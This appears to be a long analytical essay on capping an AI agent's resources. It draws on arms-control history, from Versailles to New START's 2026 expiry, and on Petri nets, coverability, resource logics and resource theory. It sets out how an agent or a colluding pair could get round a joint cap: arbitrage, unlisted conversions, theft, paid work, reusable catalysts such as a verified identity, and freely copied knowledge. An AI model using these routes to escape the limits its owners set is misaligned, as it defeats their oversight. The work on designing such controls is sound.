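The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 men, banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft, and tightly restricted heavy guns. It did not mention rockets. From about 1930, the army's weapons office paid for research on liquid-fuelled rockets, and in 1932 it hired the engineer Wernher von Braun. This work led to the V-2, which first flew successfully in 1942 and entered combat in September 1944.

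The Treaty of Versailles did not restrict rockets, which gave the German army a reason to look at them early. It is uncertain how much of the rocket programme this gap explains, because Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in 1935, before most of the money was spent.

A cap can push an actor towards a substitute that is bad at first and very good 20 years later. The V-2, for example, was a very poor replacement for bombers. Germany fired about 3,000 of them, each with a warhead of about a tonne, for a total of around 3,000 tonnes. The British air force dropped more than 4,800 tons of bombs on Dortmund in a single day in March 1945, and most of its bombers could fly again. But the United States and the Soviet Union developed the V-2's technology further, which led to the missiles that SALT I tried to limit.

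Germany also improved the ships the treaty allowed it to build. Versailles limited its new armoured ships to 10,000 tons, and Germany built "pocket battleships" of nominally that size with 11-inch guns. Hall calls the design the ultimate treaty-evading cruiser.

Drafters can try to cover weapons that do not exist yet, but broad wording can lead to disputes about its meaning. In Agreed Statement D, added to the 1972 treaty on missile defence, the two sides agreed to discuss limits on any future defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. According to the Russian International Affairs Council's *Disarmament in History and at Present*, the statement went unnoticed for a decade, until President Ronald Reagan announced a plan for space-based missile defences in 1983. Reagan's government then argued that the treaty allowed it to develop and test such systems, and its critics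 argued that it did not.

### Exchange rates written into treaties

Once several weapons can replace one another, negotiators need a way to add them up. In 1929, the United States proposed a "yardstick" that would value each cruiser by its tonnage, age and gun size. Britain and the United States never agreed on a formula, but the London Treaty included some fixed exchange rates. The United States could replace each of its last three 10,000-ton heavy cruisers with 15,166 tons of light cruisers, which had guns of 6.1 inches or less. A ton of heavy cruiser was worth about 1.5 tons of light cruiser. Countries could also move tonnage between light cruisers and destroyers, ton for ton, up to 10 percent of the receiving category's limit.

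These rates were based on the assumption that light cruisers would not be converted into heavy ones. Japan designed its *Mogami* class, nominally of 8,500 tons, to carry 15 6.1-inch guns in mountings that it could later replace with eight-inch ones. It replaced them in 1939 and 1940, after the treaty had expired. At the American rate, 8,500 tons of heavy cruiser would have used up about 12,900 tons of a light-cruiser limit.

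SALT I let each side replace old land-based missile launchers with new submarine tubes, one for one, but not the reverse. The Soviet Union could give up 210 old launchers this way and raise its limit on submarine tubes from 740 to 950. Either side could therefore exchange an old missile with one warhead for a tube that might later hold a missile with several.

SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, put missile launchers and heavy bombers under one ceiling of 2,400. It set a lower ceiling of 1,320 for missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) and bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Satellites could not show how many warheads a missile carried, so the treaty counted any missile of a type that had been tested with MIRVs as having them.

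START I (1991) went further and capped each side at 6,000 "accountable" warheads, a joint cap with fixed weights. New START (2010) counted the actual warheads on deployed missiles but kept a fixed weight for bombers:

| Treaty | Bomber | Warheads counted | Most it could carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | US, with long-range cruise missiles (first 150) | 10 | 20 |
| START I | Soviet, with long-range cruise missiles (first 180) | 8 | 16 |
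| New START | US B-52 | 1 | 20 |

These weights were far too low if the aim was to limit total destruction. Negotiators discounted bombers because they are less useful for a surprise attack. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and can turn back, while missiles arrive in minutes and cannot. Whether a weight is sensible therefore depends on the purpose of the limit.

### After New START

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The last limit was meant to stop either side from keeping spare launchers ready for a rapid expansion. The treaty did not limit stored warheads, so a state could comply by moving warheads from its missiles into storage and later move them back.

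The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates how fast they could return:

| US force | Warheads it could add | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to 800 | Days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 realistically | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Probably several years for the full number |

Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles, 200 to 300 to its submarines and hundreds to its bombers. If Russia and the United States both loaded as many warheads as they could, their deployed arsenals could nearly double. Doing so would have drawbacks even for a state with plenty of warheads. For example, a submarine whose missiles are all fully loaded cannot fire a small number of warheads at a single target.

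New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits informally for another year, but the United States had not responded by then, Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. A few days later, Russia said it would observe the limits as long as the United States did, Wolf (2026) reported in *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*. RFE/RL reported that Thomas DiNanno, a US official, told a disarmament conference that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. He objected that the treaty left out China.

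China has little reason to join. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. In August, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said Washington and Moscow were not discussing the subject. The three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised to discuss nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

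### Did total effort fall?

A treaty might reduce overall military effort even if some of that effort moves elsewhere. Craft (2000), in *An analysis of the Washington naval agreements*, found that the United States, Britain and Japan all saved money on their navies at first in the 1920s, but the savings soon shrank as they developed more advanced weapons. A University of Rochester thesis, *Arms control agreements*, found a similar pattern across treaties from 1816 to 1987, with military spending restrained for about three years after a treaty before the build-up resumed.

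The convertibility objection predicts this if substitution takes time. But the thesis also found that spending tended to fall shortly before treaties that limited weapons. States may sign when they already want to spend less, in which case both the restraint and the later increase might have happened without the treaties.

The same problem affects the most impressive reductions. The American and Russian nuclear arsenals shrank greatly after the Cold War, but the European Parliamentary Research Service attributes part of the fall in the 1990s to lower tensions and Russia's economic crisis. Woolf (2026) writes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition* that the two countries decided they needed fewer weapons and then wrote the lower numbers into treaties. Hall concludes that nobody can measure what the naval treaties saved, because nobody knows what governments would otherwise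 have paid for. In 1936, the United States did not plan to reach its permitted naval strength before 1942.

At least one limit clearly did constrain a state that wanted to exceed it. While the naval treaties were in force, Japan kept to their limits on the number and size of new battleships, even though many of its officers resented them. Within a year after the treaties expired, it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons.

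On balance, the evidence suggests that arms limits reduce military effort as well as redirect it, though the reduction often fades within a few years. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that capping one weapon moves the same amount of military power elsewhere.

### Substitution and cheating

Some states broke the rules. Hall notes that Japan declared several of its heavy cruisers at 10,000 tons when they reportedly displaced about 3,000 tons more. Germany secretly trained military pilots in the Soviet Union while the Treaty of Versailles banned it from having an air force. Better inspection might have caught both violations, but it would not have stopped states from building cruisers that actually displaced 10,000 tons or missiles with ten warheads, because those were legal.

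Large-scale cheating on nuclear limits seems to have been rare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) found that neither side is widely thought to have kept strategic weapons far above the numbers permitted by ratified, monitored US–Soviet and US–Russian limits. It counted one allegation of secret, serious cheating under the three treaties with the most extensive monitoring, a US accusation that Russia had tested a banned missile. The US State Department also reported that Russia may have slightly exceeded the New START warhead limit in 2024. So the two countries mostly got round nuclear limits legally, as the convertibility objection predicts for actors that face real enforcement.

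### Why some limits held better

The naval treaty's limit on capital ships held because the treaty also capped the size of each ship and its guns, so a navy could not make up for having fewer battleships by building bigger ones or fitting bigger guns. SALT I fixed the number of launchers but did not limit the number of warheads, and most of the growth was in warheads.

Capital ships were also easy to count. Hall points out that states could not easily hide warships, build them quickly or convert merchant ships into them. A state that wanted to exceed the limit needed years of work in a visible shipyard, which gave rivals time to respond. Under New START, by contrast, a state can return some stored warheads to bombers within days.

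*Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, adds a reason why such limits are uncommon. Inspectors must see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help the inspecting side attack it. According to the summary of this argument in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), treaties work best for weapons that look different from civilian goods and are separate from the rest of a state's economy and armed forces. Battleships fit that description well but AI does not, and *The Manhattan Trap* concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) nevertheless treats the Washington Treaty as a relevant precedent because the treaty set numerical limits on ships that nobody had yet built.

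## Testing whether a weighted limit survives every sequence of trades

Anyone who puts fixed weights on several resources, as START I did with warheads, needs to know whether an actor can raise its weighted total through a series of permitted trades. A short calculation can settle this if someone can list the trades and their rates. The calculation is needed because there are infinitely many sequences of trades, so no one can try them all.

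### Holdings as a list, trades as columns

The calculation comes from the theory of Petri nets, models that engineers use to check software, factories and communication networks. *Small Vertex Cover makes Petri Net Coverability and Boundedness Easier* (Praveen, 2010) defines a Petri net as a set of places, each holding a whole number of units, and a set of transitions, each of which removes fixed numbers of units from some places and adds fixed numbers to others. A transition can happen only if the places it takes units from hold enough of them. In a model of an agent under a cap, each place is a resource and each transition is a permitted conversion.

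Take the online shop again, with 1,000 dollars and 100 GPU-hours. Suppose a GPU-hour still costs 2 dollars to buy but now sells for only 1. The shop's holdings are the vector (1000, 100), and its conversions form a matrix with one column for each:

| | Buy a GPU-hour | Sell a GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | −2 | +1 |
| GPU-hours | +1 | −1 |

The result of many trades is the starting holdings plus the sum of the columns, each multiplied by the number of times the shop uses it. If the shop buys 300 hours and sells 50, its dollars change by −600 + 50 and its hours by 300 − 50, which leaves (450, 350). The order of the trades does not change the result, but it can affect whether the shop has enough dollars or hours for each trade.

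### Why the total cannot rise

Let yᵢ be the positive weight that the joint cap gives to resource i. The test is to compute the weighted sum of each column. If none of these sums is positive, no conversion raises the weighted total.

In the shop example, let a dollar have weight 1 and a GPU-hour have weight w. Buying a GPU-hour for $2 changes the weighted total by w − 2, so w must be at most 2 to keep the total from rising. Selling one for $1 changes the total by 1 − w, so w must also be at least 1. The limit therefore survives every sequence of these trades if w is from 1 to 2.

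Once such weights exist, every holding stays bounded for ever:

1. Let T be the weighted total of the starting holdings.
2. Each conversion leaves the total the same or lowers it, so the total never exceeds T, however many conversions the agent makes.
3. Holdings cannot be negative and the weights are positive, so no term in the sum is negative. A single term therefore cannot exceed the whole sum: yᵢMᵢ ≤ T, where Mᵢ is the amount of resource i.
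4. Dividing by the weight gives Mᵢ ≤ T/yᵢ.

*Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (Memmi, 2023) gives this bound and shows how to tighten it by taking the smallest value from several sets of weights. With w = 1, the shop's total is 1,100, so it can never hold more than 1,100 dollars. With w = 2, the total is 1,200, so it can never hold more than 600 GPU-hours. The shop can reach the first limit by selling all its hours and the second by spending all its cash, but not both at once. In other cases the true maximum is lower than the bound, because an agent cannot always turn everything it has into one resource.

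The weighted total is then a monotone, a measure of holdings that no permitted conversion can increase. Suppose the owner sets a joint cap of 1,200 and counts each GPU-hour as 1.5. The shop starts at 1,150, and each purchase or sale lowers the total by 50 cents, so the owner can check the total once and then let the shop trade as it likes.

If the shop could both buy and sell at 2 dollars, only a weight of 2 would pass, and trading would leave the total unchanged. *Structural Liveness of Conservative Petri Nets* (2025) proves a general version of this. If holdings stay bounded from any starting point and the agent can always trade back to its earlier holdings, some set of positive weights keeps the total constant, because a trade that lowered the total could not be undone.

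### When no weights exist

If the selling price rises to 3 dollars while the buying price stays at 2, no weight passes, because selling requires a weight of at least 3 and buying requires a weight of at most 2. The shop can buy an hour, sell it and end up a dollar richer with the same number of hours. If it does this ten times, each time with all its cash, it turns 1,000 dollars into about 57,650.

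Weights fail to exist only when the agent has an opportunity of this kind. For any list of conversions, exactly one of two things is true:

- Some set of positive weights exists under which no conversion raises the total.
- Some combination of conversions gives the agent more of at least one resource and less of none.

*Checking marking reachability with the state equation in Petri net subclasses* (2020) states the second condition as a test for whether holdings can grow without limit. The two conditions cannot both be true, because a combination of trades that yields a net gain would raise any total with positive weights, and the weights rule that out. Proving that one of them must be true requires Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities.

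*Separators in Continuous Petri Nets* (2022) explains the lemma geometrically, and the shop can be drawn the same way, with dollars on the horizontal axis and GPU-hours on the vertical one. Buying is an arrow two steps left and one up, and selling at 1 dollar is an arrow one step right and one down. Combinations of the two fill a wedge that opens towards the lower left, while every net gain lies in the upper right quarter. A straight line through the origin can separate the wedge from the quarter, and its slope gives the weights. When the selling price rises to 3 dollars, the wedge covers the upper right quarter, so no such line exists.

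A net gain can take several steps, none of which looks profitable alone. Suppose again that a GPU-hour sells for 1 dollar, but that the shop can also use the hour to run a language model and produce 4 million tokens of text, which sell for 60 cents per million. The shop buys the hour for 2 dollars and sells the tokens for 2.40. Comparing only the buying and selling prices of GPU-hours would miss this gain, but in the matrix it appears as two conflicting requirements. A million tokens must now have a weight of at least 0.60, so a GPU-hour must have a weight of at least 2.40, while buying still requires that weight to be at most 2.

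A computer can search for weights with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. *Checking marking reachability* notes that this takes polynomial time, so the search is practical even for long lists of resources and conversions.

The test is stricter than some owners need, because it requires holdings to stay bounded from every start. Suppose a shop can sell GPU-hours for 3 dollars each but can buy them only in blocks of 5,000 for 10,000 dollars. No weights satisfy the test, since a rich shop could profit without limit. But a shop with 1,000 dollars and 100 hours can only sell its hours, which leaves it with 1,300 dollars, too little to buy a block. Deciding whether holdings stay bounded from one particular start is far harder than finding weights. It is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with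 the size of the problem.

### Adding paid work

Suppose the shop can also do odd jobs for 20 dollars each. The new column's only nonzero entry is +20 dollars, so its weighted sum is positive under any positive weights. Selling copies of the mailing list has the same effect, because the shop keeps the list.

One remedy is to count something that the work uses up. If each job takes an hour and the shop has 72 hours, working time can be a third resource with a weight of 20 per hour. With a GPU-hour weighted at 1, the starting total is 1,000 + 100 + 72 × 20 = 2,540, so the shop can never hold more than 2,540 dollars. This works only if the agent cannot get more working time. An agent that can run ten copies of itself has 720 hours, and one that can buy compute for more copies has no fixed number of hours.

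Without such a limit, conversions alone no longer keep the agent within a joint cap, and the owner has to enforce the cap by stopping the agent whenever its next step would break it. Yamalidou, Moody and colleagues (1996), in *Control of Petri Nets Based on Place Invariants*, show how to build the mechanism. They add one more place to the net, which holds the unused room under the cap:

headroom = cap − (dollars + 1.5 × GPU-hours)

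Every action now uses or releases headroom, and the controller blocks any action that needs more than is left. With a cap of 1,200, the shop starts with headroom of 50. Two jobs reduce it to 10, so the controller blocks a third. If the shop then uses seven GPU-hours to run its own software, it frees 10.5 of headroom and can take the third job.

The controller's column entries come from a single matrix multiplication. Yamalidou and colleagues also prove that the controller is maximally permissive, meaning that it blocks only what the cap directly or indirectly forbids. The shop can keep buying, selling and computing while it waits.

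The controller has to see every relevant action and be able to block it. *Petri Net Supervisors for DES with Uncontrollable and Unobservable Transitions* (Moody and Antsaklis, 2000) deals with systems where the controller cannot always do both, so some limits cannot be enforced directly as written. The usual answer is a stricter limit that acts earlier. In an example from Yamalidou and colleagues, a cat and a mouse must be kept out of the same room in a five-room maze. The controller can lock most doors but cannot stop the cat from moving between rooms 2 and 4, so the rule has to allow at most one animal in those two rooms combined.

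Invoices like those Qwen sent in the 72-hour business trial raise the same difficulty. An owner who can block invoices but not incoming payments should count the money when the agent sends the invoice. "Money owed" then becomes another resource with a weight of 1 per dollar, so a customer's payment moves dollars from one entry to another without changing the total.

### Can the agent ever reach a given bundle?

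An owner may care less about the total than about a dangerous combination, such as enough money and enough compute for a particular project. Computer scientists use the term "coverability problem" for determining whether an agent that starts with given holdings can ever have at least the target amount of every resource at the same time.

Weights can often rule a bundle out. The original shop, for instance, buys GPU-hours at 2 dollars, sells them at 1 and does no paid work. With w = 2, a bundle of 800 dollars and 250 GPU-hours has a total of 1,300. The shop started with 1,200, so it can never hold that bundle, but it can reach 800 dollars and 200 hours by buying 100 hours. When every available set of weights permits a bundle, someone has to search the possible sequences of trades, because the bundle may still be out of reach, for example if the agent cannot afford the first step.

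That search can be extremely long. Pilipczuk, Schmitz and Sinclair-Banks (2025), in *A Note on the Parameterised Complexity of Coverability in Vector Addition Systems*, recount the history. Karp and Miller first showed that a computer can always answer the question, Lipton that it can need exponential memory, and Rackoff that exponential memory is enough. For a system of size n with d resources, the best general methods take time

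n^(2^O(d))

where O(d) stands for at most a constant multiple of d. If the exponent were exactly 2^d, a system of size 10 would take 10,000 steps with two resources, 100 million with three and 10^32 with five. *Coverability in VASS Revisited* (2023) shows that no method can do substantially better in general, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

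Determining whether the agent can reach exactly the target amounts, with nothing left over, is harder still. The time needed grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. An owner worried about what an agent could do with its resources rarely needs to know this, since an agent with more than the target amounts is at least as dangerous as one with exactly those amounts.

These are worst cases that rely on conversions arranged so that the agent must build up enormous holdings before it can proceed. Praveen notes that existing tools can handle small instances. The problem is much easier when an agent can trade resources in fractions, as it nearly can with dollars and GPU-hours. It becomes hard again when there are minimum orders or licences that an agent either has or lacks.

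### When other agents are involved

In coverability, only the agent makes choices. A more realistic question is whether the agent can reach a goal whatever its competitors do, or with help from a partner. Computer scientists write such questions in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a formal language for describing what a group of agents can guarantee. Extended versions add amounts of resources, allowing statements such as "these two agents can reach the goal with 1,000 dollars". A program called a model checker then tests the statement against a model of the system.

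*Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (Alechina, Logan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example that also shows how partners can defeat a cap. Reaching the goal takes 5 units of resource A. The first agent can turn 1 unit of B into 2 of A. Alone, it can do this only once, so it must start with 3 units of A and 1 of B. A second agent can turn 1 unit of A back into 1 of B. Together they gain 1 unit of A each cycle, so they can start with 1 unit of B and no A. A cap that stops either agent alone does not stop the pair, and the matrix shows this only if it contains both agents' conversions.

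Whether a model checker can always answer depends on how agents may produce resources:

| How agents can gain resources | Can a program always answer? |
|---|---|
| They cannot; every action uses resources or leaves them unchanged | Yes |
| They can produce resources up to a fixed amount | Yes, in exponential time |
| They can produce without limit, and doing nothing is always free | Yes, in doubly exponential time |
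| They can produce without limit, and doing nothing may be unavailable or costly | No, for several versions of the logic |
| They can produce without limit, but every action uses up something irreplaceable | Yes |

The second row describes the logic in *Model checking coalitional games in shortage resource scenarios* (Della Monica, Napoli and Parente, 2013). Its agents use private money to buy resources from a shared market, where the price can depend on how much is left. This is close to the shop's situation, except that agents cannot raise the supply of any resource above a fixed amount.

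The problem in the fourth row is undecidable, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. Della Monica and colleagues credit this result to Bulling and Farwer, who found it when they let actions produce resources as well as consume them. Alechina and colleagues trace the difference between the third and fourth rows to idling. An agent that can always wait without using resources only needs a finite plan to reach its goal, because it can then idle forever. Without that option, the checker has to establish that the agent's resources can sustain an endless series of actions.

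The last row comes from *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (Alechina and Logan, 2018). If every action uses at least one unit of something that nobody can produce, such as time or the charge in a non-rechargeable battery, every plan has to end, so the checker has only finitely many plans to examine. This holds even when agents cannot observe everything, a case that can be undecidable even when the model has no resources.

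*Model Checking Resource Bounded Systems with Shared Resources* (2015) observes that two or more unlimited resources are often the first sign of an undecidable problem, while limited resources generally do no harm because the model can list every possible amount. A joint cap that holds has the same benefit, since it limits each resource. With at most 1,100 dollars and 600 GPU-hours, the shop has at most 661,701 combinations of whole units, which a computer can check quickly. Ten resources with a thousand possible amounts each would give 10^30 combinations, so the problem would still be decidable, but solving it might be impractical.

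### A complete list with correct rates

Every result so far concerns the matrix. Memmi distinguishes between a system and an observer's model of it, and a proof about the model applies to the system only if the two agree on the points that matter. For a joint cap, the matrix must include every conversion the agent can make, at a rate at least as favorable to the agent as the real one.

The proof can fail if even one column is missing. An owner who listed only the buying and selling of GPU-hours would find weights that looked safe, but would miss that the shop could sell text at a profit. The London Naval Treaty had a similar gap, since its exchange rate between heavy and light cruisers did not account for ships like Japan's convertible *Mogami* class. Theft is another missing column. A stolen GPU-hour adds to the agent's holdings without using up any listed resource, so if the agent can steal,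 no set of positive weights passes the test.

Rates also change. An agent that can store GPU-hours may buy them this month and sell them at next month's price, so a fixed weight has to be at least the highest price at which the agent will ever sell and at most the lowest at which it will ever buy. With the shop's prices of 1 and 2 dollars, a safe weight exists until both prices more than double. Real gaps are narrower. At October's 22 percent loss on renting and subletting an H100, a price rise of slightly more than 28 percent would leave no safe weight. B200 rents rose by about that much in the six months to November.

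The owner can guard against errors in the rates by choosing a weight near the middle of the safe range. With a weight of 1.5, the shop's proof still holds if the buying price falls to 1.50 or the selling price rises to 1.50. Guarding against missing conversions is harder. Zhu and Wang's ban on unauthorised exchanges makes the list of conversions complete for anything that passes through their gateway, but the list would still miss a customer who pays the agent in GPU-hours at another data centre.

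## When a single number can measure many resources

If the weights pass the last section's test, trading never raises a weighted total, but two holdings with the same total may still not be equally useful. Suppose the online shop buys GPU-hours at 2 dollars and sells them at 1, and its owner counts each hour as 1.5 dollars. Then 300 dollars and 200 GPU-hours have the same total. But the shop can turn 300 dollars into only 150 hours, and 200 hours into only 200 dollars, so it can't convert either holding into the other.

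With a better number, we could tell exactly which conversions are possible. Mathematicians and physicists have worked out when such a number exists. Their theory also covers tools and knowledge, which do not add up the way money does.

### Resources, conversions and combinations

*A mathematical theory of resources* (Coecke, Fritz and Spekkens, 2014) builds its theory from examples in chemistry, thermodynamics and the study of communication. A resource theory has a collection of resources, the conversions that someone can carry out without using up any other resource, and a way of combining resources. People can carry out conversions one after another or side by side, and adding the empty resource to another resource changes nothing.

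In chemistry, the resources are collections of molecules and the conversions are reactions. The Haber process, for example, makes ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen and hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Formally, a resource theory is a symmetric monoidal category, written (D, ∘, ⊗, I). Its objects are the resources and its morphisms are the conversions. The operation ∘ combines conversions in sequence, ⊗ combines resources or conversions in parallel, and I is the empty resource.

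Two different ways of making ammonia are two different arrows. But someone setting a cap mostly needs to know whether an agent can make a conversion, not how. Fritz (2015), in *Resource convertibility and ordered commutative monoids*, therefore keeps only a relation, x ≥ y, which means that x converts into y. This leaves an ordered commutative monoid, a set of resources with five rules:

- x ≥ x.
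- If x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z.
- If x ≥ y and y ≥ x, then x and y count as equal.
- The order and grouping of a sum make no difference, and x + 0 = x, where 0 is the empty resource.
- If x ≥ y, then x + z ≥ y + z.

The last rule means that a conversion still works when unused resources are present. For example, methane still burns in oxygen if a sealed jar of zinc is in the room. A Petri net, like the shop's table of trades, is a compact way to write down such a monoid.

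Fritz points out that x ≥ y can also mean that x can substitute for y, as when Alice can do Bob's job but Bob cannot do hers. The mathematics is the same, so the results below apply to substitution as well as conversion.

A monotone is now any function f for which x ≥ y implies f(x) ≥ f(y). It is additive if f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y), as a weighted total is. In chemistry, the number of hydrogen atoms is an additive monotone, since no reaction changes it. Comparing such numbers can rule out a conversion but rarely confirms that one is possible. A molecule of methane (CH₄) has as many hydrogen atoms as two molecules of water, but it cannot become water without oxygen.

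### Three conditions for one number

Fritz proved exactly when a single additive monotone can settle every question of convertibility, so that x ≥ y whenever f(x) ≥ f(y), and only then. Write x > y if x converts into y but y does not convert into x. One number is enough if and only if three conditions hold:

1. For any x and y, either x ≥ y or y ≥ x.
2. If x > y, then x + z > y + z for every z.
3. If x > y > z, there is a number ε between 0 and 1 such that, for any positive whole number n and any k up to εn, (n − k)x + kz > ny > kx + (n − k)z.

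The third condition means that no resource is infinitely valuable compared with another. Suppose x, y and z are worth 3, 2 and 1 dollars, so that a hundred y's are worth 200 dollars. A hundred x's are worth 300 dollars, and replacing 40 of them with z's leaves 220, which is still more than the y's are worth. A hundred z's are worth 100 dollars, and replacing 40 of them with x's raises that to 180, which is still less than the y's are worth. The condition therefore holds with ε = 0.4.

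If all three conditions hold, f is unique apart from the choice of unit. The conversions would then determine the weights of a joint cap, so nobody would need to negotiate them.

The first condition fails in a simple example from Coecke and colleagues, where the only resources are apples and bananas and people can only eat them. Eating cannot turn three apples and one banana into one apple and three bananas, or the reverse. The condition also fails whenever exchange is lossy. At the shop's prices, for example, you can neither buy an hour for 1.50 dollars nor sell one for that much.

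The convertibility objection is strongest when resources can be exchanged freely and without loss. In that case, however, a single number can measure them perfectly, so a joint cap can answer the objection. When some value is lost in the exchange, a joint cap is less exact, but a cap on one resource is also harder to evade.

The second condition fails for passwords. An agent with a password can do more than an agent without it, but if both receive a copy of the password, they can do the same things. Fritz reduces this to a monoid with two elements, 0 and 1, in which 1 + 1 = 1.

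The third condition would fail if a key let its holder print any sum of money once, but no sum of money could buy the key. An additive monotone would have to assign the key at least as much value as any number of dollars, which is possible only if it assigns a dollar zero value. But then it would assign 5 dollars and 10 dollars the same value.

The theorem closely resembles one by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about when a single utility function can represent a person's preferences. Fritz expects the conditions to be too strong for many practical cases.

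### The best rate in bulk

One number has a better chance of working for large quantities. A supplier might sell two GPU-hours for 4 dollars but refuse to sell one for 2, and this obstacle disappears for anyone who buys many. The rate from x to y is the largest number of y's per x that someone can obtain when converting many at once:

R(x → y) = sup { m/n : nx ≥ my }

Here nx means n copies of x, and "sup" is the value that the ratios reach or approach from below. Fritz proved that

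R(x → y) = inf f(x)/f(y)

where f ranges over all additive monotones with f(y) ≠ 0, and "inf" is in simple cases just the smallest value. The formula assumes that people can discard x and y freely, and that some universal resource, such as money, can produce or absorb all the others. It also lets the person converting add a little of the universal resource, as long as the amount per copy becomes negligible.

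Suppose the shop has 1,000 dollars and 100 GPU-hours, and each job it wants to do takes 1 dollar and 1 GPU-hour. Apart from the choice of unit, its additive monotones count a dollar as 1 and an hour as w, where w is between 1 and 2. The ratio is

(1,000 + 100w) / (1 + w)

This is 550 when w = 1 and falls to 400 when w = 2, so the shop can do 400 jobs. To do them, it buys 300 hours for 600 dollars, which leaves it with 400 hours and 400 dollars.

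If each job instead takes 20 dollars and 1 hour, the lowest ratio is about 52, at w = 1. Hours are now plentiful and the shop has to sell some, so the selling price matters instead of the buying price. No single weight gives the right answer for both kinds of job.

An owner who wants to allow exactly what the shop could obtain from its starting holdings therefore needs two limits:

dollars + GPU-hours ≤ 1,100

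dollars + 2 × GPU-hours ≤ 1,200

A single limit of 1,150, with each hour counted as 1.5, would be looser. It would allow the shop to hold up to 766 hours if it earned extra money, although the shop could never get more than 600 by trading its starting holdings.

Fritz proved that it is enough to check the extreme monotones, the ones that are not mixtures of others. The shop has two, with w = 1 and w = 2, and they merge into one if the buying and selling prices are equal. More generally, if people can discard every resource and a universal resource exists, a single number is enough in bulk exactly when round trips lose nothing:

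R(x → y) × R(y → x) = 1

This holds for all pairs of resources with finite rates. Real markets can come fairly close to converting without loss. If an H100 rents for $3.53 an hour and sublets for $2.74, a dollar converted into H100 time and back returns 78 cents, so the product of the two rates is 0.78. An owner who counts each hour as $3.11 is within 14 percent of both prices, which is probably accurate enough for most caps.

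Other collections of resources need many more numbers. In *Additive monotones for resource theories of parallel-combinable processes with discarding*, Fong and Nava-Kopp (2015) give the example of encodings, which assign a symbol to each item on a list and may assign the same symbol to several items. People can rename items and symbols, add one-to-one encodings and discard spare parts. One encoding then converts into another exactly when, for every whole number i except 1, the first has at least as many symbols that stand for exactly i items as the second. Since i can be any other whole number, no fixed number of limits covers every encoding.

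A complete set of monotones always exists, but it may be useless in practice. Coecke and colleagues construct one by testing whether a given holding converts into each possible target, which requires one test per resource. A complete set of additive monotones may not exist, partly because some resources help with a conversion without being used up.

### Tools that come back

A catalyst makes a conversion possible and comes back unchanged. Formally, c is a catalyst for converting a into b if a does not convert into b, but a + c ≥ b + c. In Fritz's everyday example, the catalyst is a set of tools:

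timber + nails + saw + hammer ≥ table + saw + hammer

Lipka-Bartosik, Wilming and Ng (2024), in *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory*, illustrate the idea with the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one rod to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This is impossible with only two rods, but a third rod makes it possible, even though that rod is empty at the start and the end.

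A cap on consumption misses catalysts because the agent does not consume them. For instance, an agent can use the same verified identity any number of times to turn money into rented GPUs. Ye and Tan's budget would record the money spent but not the identity that made the spending possible.

Adding the identity to a joint cap does not solve the problem. If f is additive, then a + c ≥ b + c gives

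f(a) + f(c) ≥ f(b) + f(c)

and f(c) cancels, which leaves f(a) ≥ f(b). Any additive monotone must therefore value timber and nails at least as highly as a table, even when their owner has no saw. In the same way, it must treat an agent's dollars as if the agent could spend them on GPUs, whether or not it can pass an identity check. The cap is then too strict for agents without an identity. If the owner lowers the weights to suit them, it is too loose for agents that have one.

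An owner can sometimes ration how long an agent uses a catalyst. A GPU is a catalyst, since a tenant returns it in working order, but data centres charge for it by the hour, and nobody can use the same hour twice. Rationing time works because a chip can do only so much computing at once. It works less well for a password that a thousand agents can use at the same time, so the owner has to control access to it instead.

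Other helpers wear out, and a cap can count that wear. Lipka-Bartosik and colleagues give the example of clocks, which gradually lose the ability to keep time unless they keep receiving energy. The second email service that Qwen used in the 72-hour business trial wore out in a similar sense when it blocked the agent after 113 messages.

Taking a catalyst away may also only slow the agent down. Hydrogen peroxide breaks down into water and oxygen quickly with manganese dioxide, but it still breaks down slowly on its own. Fritz has to decide which reactions are too slow to count as possible, and an owner who withholds a tool similarly has to judge how much delay is enough.

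### Why knowledge that can be copied counts for nothing

Let k be something that its holder can copy and discard freely, such as a recipe. Then k ≥ k + k and k ≥ 0. For any additive monotone f:

1. Copying gives f(k) ≥ f(k) + f(k), so f(k) is at most 0.
2. Discarding gives f(k) ≥ f(0). Since f(0) = 0, f(k) is at least 0.
3. So f(k) = 0.

Therefore, if a joint cap limits a weighted sum of resources and conversions cannot raise that sum, knowledge has zero weight in it. A company could spend years developing a recipe and share it with every agent it owns without adding to the sum.

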